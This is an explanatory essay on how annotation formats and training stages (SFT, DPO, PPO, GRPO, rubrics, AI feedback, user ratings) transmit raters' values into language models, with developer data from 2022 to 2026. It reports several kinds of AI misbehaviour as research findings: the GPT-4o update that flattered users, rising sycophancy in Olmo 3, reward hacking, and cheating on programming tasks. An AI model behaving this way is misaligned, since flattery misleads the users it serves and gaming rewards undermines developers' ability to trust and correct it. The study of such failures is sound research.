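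No rater wrote the answers in either dataset. The experiment shows how strongly example answers shape a model's opinions, and answers written by people would presumably train the model in the same way, since the SFT loss covers every token regardless of who wrote it. But the experiment doesn't show how consistent the opinions of a real group of writers would be, or how many of their answers would involve opinions.

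SFT seems to be the most important stage in much larger models too. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which also go through other stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones and cheating on a programming task. The team also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly throughout, which the team had not expected.

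This is an informal report, and the Google DeepMind team doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The team attributes the behaviours to pretraining and SFT together, without separating their effects. The similarity doesn't mean that reinforcement learning could not have changed these behaviours, since it may have had little effect because Google mostly used it to improve something else. The team also doesn't state how much of the SFT data people wrote.

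There is similar evidence about attitudes to risk, which would affect advice on lending to the brother. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, by fitting each one's choices to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. It reports no systematic change from DPO or the reinforcement learning that followed, and suggests that SFT may be the main source of the differences between versions. On one of its two kinds of question, most of the fitted values barely changed between SFT and DPO. On the other kind they changed more, and most shifted in the same direction in three Olmo models, so DPO may have had some effect.

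A follow-up post from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that trying to remove an unwanted value from a model by deleting the example answers that express it often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who deleted every stern answer about relatives who borrow money might still end up with a stern model, perhaps because answers on other subjects convey the same attitude. This makes it harder to trace a value to any one rater.

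### The value gap

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard sets of comparisons, one judged by Anthropic's crowdworkers and the other, UltraFeedback, judged by AI. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model. They concluded that this stage changed the models' stances little or not at all.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the researchers' figures. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. The researchers call these changes low, but 0.27 is about 70% of the 0.38 that they present as a large effect of SFT. DPO's largest change on the three topics in the same table was 0.13. Preference optimisation moved the models less than SFT had on immigration, but its effect on some topics was noticeable.

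Bhatia and colleagues explain the small changes by a small *value gap*, the difference in expressed values between the preferred and the rejected answer. They measure it as the distance between the two answers' stances:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(p_s^{\text{chosen}} - p_s^{\text{rejected}}\big)^2}$$

Here *s* runs over the stances support, neutral and oppose, and *p* is the probability that the answer takes that stance. If both answers about the brother firmly advise against the loan, the gap is 0, even if one is twice as long. If one firmly supports lending and the other firmly opposes it, the gap is √2 (about 1.41), the largest possible. In both standard datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

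A small gap matters because preference training raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It does little to reinforce or discourage whatever the two answers have in common. This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, in which the artificial rater had little effect until the candidate answers differed in values.

When comparisons reveal little about a value, how the reward model scores it may come from pretraining, because developers normally build reward models from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They examined how each model scored possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement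 and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences, gave their highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and "Love".

The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, so that only the underlying language model differed. The difference between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed during training. In one run with about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference substantially. Even with that many, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both.

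One-word answers differ greatly from advice about a loan, and Christian and colleagues trained only small models. Even so, a reward model may start out favouring the user's freedom or the family, and a rater who contributes a few hundred comparisons will do little to change that. More comparisons did narrow the difference, so preference data can override at least part of what a reward model inherits.

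### Comparisons with opposing answers

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the value gap was the cause by building a dataset with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to their eleven topics and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version, the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows how much the preferred stance rose in the Llama model trained on WildChat.

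| Topic | DPO, support preferred | DPO, opposition preferred | PPO, support preferred | PPO, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Action on climate change | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | 0.00 | +0.14 |

DPO could therefore shift the model's stances, which it had not done with ordinary data. The researchers describe it as amplifying stances the model already held and only partly moving the model towards others. That description fits the immigration results but not the abortion results, where a rise of 0.90 means that at least 90% of the final answers expressed opposition.

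PPO also seems to preserve whatever SFT taught, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. Reducing the penalty did allow larger changes. But they also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. They took these settings from earlier work, and the settings may explain part of the difference between the methods.

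PPO also changed values much more when it started from a model trained on Alpaca. Training that model to prefer opposition raised its opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for DPO. The paper's appendix prints identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model, presumably by mistake, so it is unclear which model they describe. Either way, they are a reason not to assume that PPO always leaves values unchanged.

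The constructed data differed from ordinary comparisons in more than the value gap. Every prompt concerned a topic on the test, and on each topic every label favoured the same side. Real raters would have disagreed about immigration, and most of their comparisons would have been about other topics. The large shifts show that comparisons can carry values into a model, but they don't show that opposing answers alone would give ordinary raters this much influence.

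All 9,453 comparisons were about the tested topics, while WildChat's roughly 256,000 training conversations were about anything users had brought up. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude from the shift per example that one comparison is worth many demonstrations.

### When the training data are divided

If some raters would lend to the brother and others would not, the size of the majority matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied it in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using questions from OpinionQA on which the majority answers of two groups differed. One pair of groups was Democrats and Republicans, and the others differed in education or religion. The researchers reworded about half of the questions many times to make training examples, and built eleven sets of training data. The share of answers that matched the first group's opinion rose from 0%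 to 100% across the sets, in steps of 10 percentage points.

They trained three language models along five paths. All began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. GRPO is the algorithm that many developers use with rubrics. To see which group a trained model resembled, the researchers computed an agreement score:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

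Here *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer, and *n*₂ is the number on which it gave the second group's. Suppose 60% of the training answers match the Democratic majority, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 72 questions and the Republican answer to 24. Its agreement score is 0.75, so training has amplified the majority by 0.15.

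All five paths amplified the majority on questions covered in training. The effect was weaker on new questions, where the models still moved towards the larger group, but the shift levelled off once either group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

Amplification after SFT alone is surprising, because SFT should in theory teach a model to reproduce a 60–40 split. The way the researchers recorded answers explains part of it. They took the model's most probable option, so a model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would score 1. However, they report that the pattern remained when they used the full probabilities, so real training must also depart from the theory.

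The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified the majority least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers. If all the sampled answers give the same option, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. But the earlier stages in this experiment used balanced data, so the model would also have stayed close to balanced if the GRPO stage had done very little.

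### Undoing an earlier preference

A second experiment supports that description. Liu and colleagues used SFT to give eleven copies of a Llama model different political leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tried to bring each score back to 0.5. A second round of SFT always succeeded when 40% to 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO retained more of the original leaning. Evenly divided data left the models near where they had started, and a model with an extreme leaning needed data that clearly favoured the other side. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance to certain models with any mixture of data.

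The theory behind the methods predicts the difference between SFT and DPO. Suppose a chatbot advises against lending to the brother with probability *p*₀, and a share *q* of the new training data favours that advice. After SFT, the new probability *p* should equal *q*, wherever the model started. After DPO, it should satisfy this equation:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

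λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the raters are evenly divided, *q* is 0.5, the last term is zero and the model doesn't change. If the chatbot advises against the loan only 1% of the time and λ is 0.1, it takes a 61% majority of raters to bring it to 50%. If it does so only 0.01% of the time, it takes 72%.

The equation also helps explain the large shifts that Bhatia and colleagues found with their constructed comparisons. When every comparison favours the same side, *q* is 1 and the last term has no upper limit, so the model keeps moving until training stops.

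Raters who compare answers therefore start with a model already shaped by whoever wrote the example answers. If those writers taught the model to recommend lending, an evenly divided group of raters will leave that advice in place. Comparisons can still amplify a majority preference, as in the example of the deferential answer that 60% of raters preferred.

Earlier training can also continue to affect a model after its answers have changed. Liu and colleagues told their trained models to ignore previous instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Models trained in two stages switched on 14% of the relevant questions if they had been Democratic after both stages, and on 39% if they had been neutral after the first. This difference had not shown up in the final agreement score.

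Values can also spread from one model to another. The researchers had models with strong political leanings answer 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or the meaning of sentences, then trained smaller models on the answers. Although none of the questions called for an opinion, the smaller models moved towards their teachers' leanings in every combination the researchers tried. When a developer trains a new model on answers written by an older one, the new model may therefore acquire the values of the older model's raters.

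The main weakness of these experiments is that the models only had to pick the number of an option. A demonstration therefore contained little more than the choice, about as much information as a comparison. This makes the training methods easier to compare, but it removes the extra information that most distinguishes demonstrations from the other formats.

### From training methods to annotation formats

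These experiments vary the data and the algorithm, so drawing conclusions about formats from them requires several further assumptions. SFT learns from demonstrations, and DPO and PPO learn from comparisons. Even if SFT sets a model's values, we would need those assumptions to conclude that demonstrations carry raters' values furthest.

GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's demonstrations, another OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, and Liu and colleagues took theirs from survey majorities, so these experiments don't directly test demonstrations written by people. Human writers might express their values less consistently than GPT-3.5 expressed its caution, in which case SFT would pass on a weaker signal. Anthropic's comparisons are the clearest case of human raters at work in these experiments, but a model wrote the answers they compared.

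Some of SFT's apparent strength may also be due to the order of training, since SFT comes before the comparisons, when the model has the most to learn about answering questions. The second round of SFT in the work by Liu and colleagues is evidence against this, because it came last and still readily changed the models' leanings. However, that result comes from the multiple-choice test.

Data collected in one format can also be used for more than one kind of training. A developer can pair a rater's written answer with the model's own, mark the rater's as preferred, and train on the pair with DPO. The developer can also use the answers that raters scored highest for SFT. A format's influence therefore depends on how the developer uses the rater's work.

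### Ranking the formats

With those reservations, the table ranks the formats by how far they are likely to carry a rater's values, first for a single judgment and then for all the judgments a typical developer collects. A rank of 1 means the most influence.

| Format | One judgment | All judgments together | Confidence in the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rubrics or general rules | 1 | 2 | Low |
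| Demonstration | 2 | 1 | Moderate |
| Edit | 3 | 5 | Low |
| Comparison or ranking | 4 | 3 | Moderate, but depends on the value gap |
| Rating scale | 4 | 4 | Low |
| Yes-or-no judgment on a rule | 6 | 6 | Low |
| Red-teaming prompt | 7 | 7 | Low |

Writing rules ranks first for how far a single judgment carries, because one rule can apply to many answers. A criterion written for a single prompt applies to far fewer and would rank nearer the middle of the table. The top rank is inferred from how rubric scores work, since none of these experiments tracked a model's values while training it on rubrics.

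The overall effect of rubrics and rules is harder to judge. Developers often train on them with GRPO, which shifted opinions least in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. But the reward in those experiments depended on picking an option, while a rubric can reward many features of a long answer. If later work finds that reinforcement learning on rubrics leaves a model's values much as SFT set them, rubrics should rank below comparisons.

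The evidence best supports ranking demonstrations first overall. Tests on Llama and Gemini models suggest that SFT is the stage that matters most, and tests on Olmo support this more weakly. The tests covered topics from immigration to cheating on programming tasks. The evidence on the effect of a single demonstration is thinner and comes mainly from the LIMA project, where adding 30 conversations greatly improved the model's replies in longer chats. The improvement was in quality, not values. The overall ranking assumes that people write a good share of the examples. If models write nearly all of them, the raters' influence passes to whoever chooses the models and the prompts.

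Edits rank below demonstrations because an edited answer keeps most of the draft, often including its advice.

The rank of comparisons could change most, depending on the candidate answers. With ordinary answers, comparisons belong well below demonstrations, because raters rarely get to choose between values. When the answers took opposing sides and the raters were unanimous, DPO moved stances on abortion by 0.84 or more, a larger shift than any Bhatia and colleagues highlight for SFT. A developer could give raters much more influence without changing the format by asking for one answer in favour of lending to the brother and one against. This would also increase the risk that a slim majority decides what nearly every user hears.

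Per judgment, rating scales rank equally with comparisons because no experiment here distinguishes their effects, and developers often convert scores into comparisons before training. Comparisons probably have more influence overall because developers have relied on them more.

A yes-or-no verdict mostly carries the values of whoever wrote the rule, unless the rule is vague. A rule against "harmful" answers, for example, leaves the moral judgment to the rater. Red-teaming carries rater values the least far because raters influence which cases are covered, but someone else usually decides how the model should respond.

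### The missing experiment

None of these studies had the same raters use several formats and then trained a model on the data from each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students score and compare answers, but they studied only the judgments, not models trained on them. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on scores and on comparisons, but the feedback came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A better test would recruit two groups of raters who disagree about something, such as what people owe their relatives. The researchers would first survey the raters to measure how far apart the groups were. The raters would then work on the same prompts in every format, in random order and with weeks between formats, so that their comparisons did not just repeat the answers they had written. For each format, the researchers would train one copy of the same model on each group's work and ask both copies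 new questions.

The influence of a format *f* could then be the share of the groups' disagreement that reappears in the models:

$$I_f = \frac{m_A - m_B}{h_A - h_B}$$

Here *h* is the share of each group that would advise against lending, and *m* is how often the model trained on that group's work gives that advice. Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B would advise against lending, and their models do so 70% and 45% of the time. The influence is the 25-point gap between the models divided by the 50-point gap between the groups, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean the format carried none of the disagreement into the models, and a value above 1 would mean training amplified it.

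The researchers would need to separate the effect of the format from that of the training method. They could use more than one method with some formats, for example by using the written answers both for SFT and as the preferred answers in DPO. They would also need to test comparisons twice, once with ordinary candidate answers and once with answers chosen to disagree about the loan. Otherwise, comparisons might do poorly only because the candidate answers differed little in values.

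Anyone comparing formats would also have to decide whether to measure influence per judgment or per hour of work. A rater might make dozens of comparisons in the time it takes to write one good answer, so the format that ranks first per judgment could rank last per hour. Developers pay for hours, so they would probably care more about the hourly ranking. A rater who wanted the model to reflect their view of family loans would care about both rankings.

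## How did the mix of formats change from 2022 to 2025?

The first assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic learned mainly from answers that people had written or chosen. By 2025, the developers who described their training in most detail used models to write most of the answers and models or software to judge many of them.

### What developers have reported

The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and Touvron and colleagues at Meta. The 2024 rows draw on Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) and *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe released with all its data. The 2025 rows draw on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and later analyses of both models. Information on Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models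 beyond Human Supervision* (2026). "Undisclosed" means these sources give no number.

| Pipeline | Human demonstrations | Human comparisons or scores | Red-team attacks | Supplied by models or automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | None reported | The ranked answers; reward scores on 31,144 further prompts |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | None | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness | About 44,000 comparisons made during attacks | The compared answers |
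| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Undisclosed, by over 350 people | The compared answers; some safe answers for fine-tuning, number undisclosed |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Answers for fine-tuning, share undisclosed |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 scored items | Undisclosed | Over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training |
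| Tülu 3 (2024) | Part of the released data | None reported | No separate count | The compared answers; automatic checks in the last stage |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Automatic checks; about 600,000 reasoning examples and many of about 200,000 others |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Rewards from explicit criteria, amount undisclosed |
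| Olmo 3 (2025) | No separate count | None in at least 250,000 pairs | No separate count | Both answers in those pairs; automatic checks in the last stage |

OpenAI counted rankings, while Meta counted pairs. OpenAI's 33,207 rankings contain between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs, depending on how many answers each contractor had to order. Meta's total for Llama 2 is therefore 43 times OpenAI's number of rankings, but only 1.2 to 7 times its number of pairs.

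Some of OpenAI's 12,725 demonstrations are variations on the same piece of work. Early in the project, contractors wrote general instructions, each with several examples of how to follow it, and the researchers built multiple training examples from a single instruction by sampling different sets of those examples. The demonstrations were also short, with answers averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for customers' prompts.

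Anthropic's red-teaming figure of 44,000 counts comparisons between answers. A conversation usually contained about four comparisons, so the figure represents roughly 11,000 conversations, out of the 38,961 attacks in the company's wider red-teaming project.

Nvidia writes that it relied on only about 20,000 human-annotated items for all of Nemotron's alignment training. That figure seems to leave out human work in public datasets. The company also used human-annotated data for answering questions about documents, and part of PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on the individual steps of mathematical solutions.

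Meta's paper on Llama 3 does not give totals, but the company's model cards give partial figures. The card for the first Llama 3 models, in April 2024, mentions over 10 million human-annotated examples without dividing them by format. The card for Llama 3.1, three months later, instead mentions over 25 million synthetically generated examples. But the paper, published the same month as that second card, describes collecting new human preferences in every round of training, so Meta was still paying raters.

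### From writing answers to choosing them

OpenAI collected 2.6 rankings per demonstration in 2022, and Meta collected 51 comparisons per demonstration in 2023. Meta shifted its annotation effort to comparisons after finding that its fine-tuned model often wrote as well as its annotators.

Meta also switched entirely to comparisons for safety, after collecting a few thousand safety demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues had noticed that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt that might provoke unsafe behaviour, then picked the safest of several answers according to Meta's guidelines.

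Anthropic was already training without demonstrations in 2022. Its researchers started from a model trained to behave as though a helpful prompt always came before its input, and improved it using only comparisons. They also hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the test may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail. Still, the result gave developers who saw it little reason to pay for thousands of written answers.

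Comparisons also go out of date faster than demonstrations. A good demonstration remains a good answer however much the model changes, but a reward model learns to judge the answers that raters have seen, and it can quickly lose accuracy when the language model starts writing differently. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models to write the answers. Part of the growth in comparisons came from this technical requirement, and is weak evidence of how much developers valued raters' opinions.

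Meta's raters had more control than an ordinary comparison allows. They wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers, so a rater who cared about family loans could ask about them. Meta chose the two-answer format mainly to collect the widest variety of prompts. For Llama 3, Meta also let some raters edit the answer they had chosen to improve it. The training data ranked the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer third. A rater who disliked both pieces of advice about the brother could therefore write a third.

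How long a rater's choice stayed in use depended on the training method. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preferences it had, but ran DPO only on the latest batches. A choice from an early round could still influence the reward model's scores, but it no longer trained the language model directly.

Meta published both the numbers and its reasons for shifting from having raters write responses to having them compare responses. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable numbers for their later models, so any claim that they made the same shift is an inference.

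### From human choices to AI feedback

Next, a model replaced people in judging which answers were harmful. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to criticize and revise its own answers. The revised answers became examples for fine-tuning. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and Anthropic trained the reward model on its choices. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

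This replaced the red-teamers' choices, which had taught the model little about how to decline well, and spared people from reading disturbing text. It also moved the decision about what counts as harmful from the crowdworkers to whoever wrote the principles and to the model that applied them.

Later methods gave more of the work to models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes systems in which a language model labels preferences for a reward model or supplies the reward directly during training. In Self-Principled Critique Tuning, a successor to Constitutional AI, the model also generates the principles for each task. A developer using it for the question about the brother would not have to decide beforehand whether honesty or respect for the user's choice mattered more, because the model would propose both the standard and the verdict.

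Nemotron-4 340B is the clearest documented case of large-scale AI feedback. Nvidia says it took this approach because high-quality human data takes time and money to collect, and because existing public datasets were becoming inadequate for the best models. The company had models write prompts, play both the user and the assistant in conversations, and produce several answers to each prompt.

At first, a language model chose the better answer. Nvidia ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and kept the pair only if the model chose the same answer both times. This guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first. It also removes close cases where the model's choice changes, which might include the two answers about the brother.

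Nvidia later replaced this language model judge with its own reward model, trained on the 10,000 human-scored items. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, the reward model picked the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model. Human judgment therefore still shaped the ratings, but through a model that could judge as many pairs as Nvidia wanted.

How often AI judges agree with people depends on the task. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues tested GPT-4 on comparisons made by Meta's raters. It agreed with the raters on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs, while Meta's own reward models, trained on those raters' choices, agreed on 63.2% and 64.5%. In *TaP* (2025), a study of 300 prompts, people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Models agreed with people at about that rate or higher, up to 90.33%. The two tests used different answers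 and instructions, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress.

In the TaP study, the models also agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This is convenient for a developer who regards disagreement as noise, but AI judges may agree almost unanimously even where people disagree because their values differ. If people split 60 to 40 over the brother and the judges all choose the majority's answer, the minority's answer is missing from the data even before any amplification in training.

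*ALMA* (2024) tested how little human annotation a developer could use. The researchers started with the pretrained Llama 3 model and a small set of human examples, and had the model generate its own training data over eleven rounds. The resulting model came close to Meta's Llama 3 assistant on several benchmarks with less than 1% of the human annotation. However, the researchers tracked progress with scores from a reward model. The result is good evidence that AI feedback can reproduce a chatbot's general quality, but weaker evidence that it can reproduce what Meta's raters thought about any particular moral question.

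### Checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers could often do without a judge's opinion. For Nemotron, Nvidia kept the comparison format designed for people but used software to mark the preferred response. The software compared attempts at mathematics problems with known answers, and a short program checked whether responses followed instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

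*Tulu 3* made such checks a separate final training stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, software checks the attempt, and the result is used as the reward, so no reward model is needed to estimate what a person would have preferred.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went much further in January 2025. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without any demonstrations. Its reward came from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because a language model trained this heavily can find ways to score well without answering well.

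R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek brought human preferences back in two ways. One was a new rule that, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), rewarded the model for the proportion of words in the intended language. Software can count those words, but somebody at DeepSeek had to decide that readers would want reasoning in one language and how much to reward it.

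The other was editing, in which human annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style and another DeepSeek model then refined the text. DeepSeek fine-tuned its pretrained model on such examples before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the finished model tends to call itself "I", while R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person. A comparatively small amount of editing seems to have helped set the model's manner, much as the few hundred researcher-written answers did for LIMA.

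It is unclear how small the collection was. The review puts it in the thousands, while Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it at more than 100,000. Neither figure shows how many examples people rewrote.

DeepSeek then generated about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only those with correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, role-play and other general tasks. Some of the general examples came from an earlier model's fine-tuning data, so people may have written some of them. The last stage used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for everything else, including helpfulness and harmlessness.

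That division limits what checkable rewards can replace. A program can check a sum, but it can't check advice about the brother in the same way, because there is no correct answer to compare the advice with. Automatic checks took over judgments that mostly tested raters' skill, but developers still needed a source of values for the rest. The checks may have reduced the number of human judgments much more than they reduced raters' influence over a model's values.

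### From crowdworkers to experts

Anthropic recruited most of its early raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting US workers whom the site had recognized for good work. It hired others through Upwork, a freelancing site, but the Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic selected people for the quality of their conversations rather than for subject expertise.

By 2025, developers were openly recruiting specialists. In September, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 people, mostly generalists, from the team that labelled data for its chatbot. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers to write prompts and build financial models for training.

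Test developers were recruiting specialists too. For example, clinicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and legal and financial experts wrote PRBench's.

Two causes seem likely. Once a model handles everyday requests well, a rater without specialist knowledge may not be able to think of a task it fails or notice a subtle mistake. Checkable rewards and rubrics also need somebody to write the problem, the solution or the criteria, which is harder than choosing between two answers. Neither xAI's announcement nor the report on OpenAI proves that these were the reasons, and they cover only two companies.

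Replacing crowdworkers with experts changes the error rate, and it can also change which answers score well. A former banker writing a rubric for the question about the brother might treat it as a matter of credit risk and give most of the points for assessing his ability to repay, while a family therapist might give most of them for protecting the relationship. Both would be using real expertise, but whoever chose the profession would already have settled part of the answer.

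### Users as raters

Users can also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which is a two-point scale without guidelines. The developer doesn't screen these users, and most answers probably get no click at all. Unlike paid raters, who have nothing at stake, users are judging advice about their own lives, so someone who has already decided to lend to the brother has a reason to approve of the answer that agrees.

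Ordinary users had influenced training before, though less directly. OpenAI's customers wrote 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's rankings, but contractors judged the answers. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on public preference data as well as its own. The largest public collection contained over a million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers.

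OpenAI gave users a more direct role in training with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

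A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward puts the deferential answer about the brother 0.3 points behind the candid one, while users' clicks put it 0.5 points ahead. The combined reward is

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w\, R_{\text{users}}$$

where *w* is the weight on the clicks. With the same assumptions as in the earlier example of the two answers (equally likely at the start, and a penalty λ of 0.1), training on the main reward alone would make the model give the deferential answer 5% of the time. With a *w* of 0.5 it would do so 38% of the time, and with a *w* of 1, 88%. These are invented numbers, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. But nobody would have had to remove the rule against flattery for the model to start flattering people.

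OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. It is better evidence about the checks OpenAI made before release. Automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so users' approval, already a reward in training, also became a reason to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

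### The number of judgments and their influence

Raters can keep their influence even as the number of human judgments falls. Nvidia used 10,000 items scored by annotators to train the reward model that filtered Nemotron's synthetic conversations and ranked most of the 300,000 preference pairs in the last stage of training. If the annotators had a habit, such as giving high scores to confident advice, the reward model could have repeated it in every one of those rankings. Similarly, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI had people check part of an initial set of about a million pairs and left tens of millions more to models.

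A large set of judgments can also include few about values. Among the prompts that OpenAI's contractors labelled by type, only 1.1% of those used for InstructGPT's rankings and 0.3% of those used for demonstrations asked for a moral judgment. If these shares held across all the data, there would be about 365 such rankings and 38 such demonstrations. The real number of relevant judgments was surely higher, because values also come up in prompts that don't ask about morality, as in the example of the brother. But most of the data must have taught the model about other things.

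Data without human judgments can still change how a model treats people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the preference data for Olmo 3. For 125,000 pairs, developers used a method called delta learning, in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. Nobody judged those pairs, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer would be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

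After training on this data, Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled, and it stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the unjudged pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the judged ones. No rater or user had chosen flattery, and the model had apparently learned it from differences between the two Qwen models' answers.

This complicates the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that preference training with ordinary data changes a model's stances little. Pairs that differ mainly in style may teach a model to agree with the user more easily than they change its opinions on immigration. It also means that someone must still be responsible for the result when there are no raters. In this case the relevant decision was which two models to use, and the people who made it were presumably thinking about quality.

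### Closed laboratories and developments in 2026

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026) states that most large training pipelines still rely mainly on preferences between two answers. This is compatible with the table, because the comparison format remained in use while models took over much of the judging. A preference for one answer can come from any of the four sources of feedback the survey lists, which are people's explicit judgments, users' behaviour, models' judgments and automatic checks.

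The survey also suggests why the format has persisted. In an analysis of Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, simple preferences contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and written comments added only a little. The test favours comparisons because its target was itself a preference. Comments are still more useful, according to the survey, for finding out where an answer went wrong or why annotators disagreed.

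Rubrics spread further in 2026. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (October 2026) calls them a common way to grade work that software can check only in part, from clinical conversations to reproducing research. Its own system grades AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Before applying a rubric, the grader compares the agent's claims with a record of what the agent did and with the final state of the files or software. For example, if an agent reports that it has sent the brother a repayment plan, the grader looks for the sent message. This removes some of the grader's discretion, but whoever writes the rubric still decides whether sending the plan was a good idea.

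Some systems now train the model that writes the rubrics together with the model being graded. Others have gone back to comparisons, using a model to judge repeated contests between answers that a rubric cannot separate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues that rewards in specialist fields are still grounded in human judgment, because medical records, conversations and professional standards determine what the judging model learns to value. This is persuasive for medicine, which has such standards. For a question about a loan to a brother, the judging model would need another source for its standard, perhaps its own earlier training.

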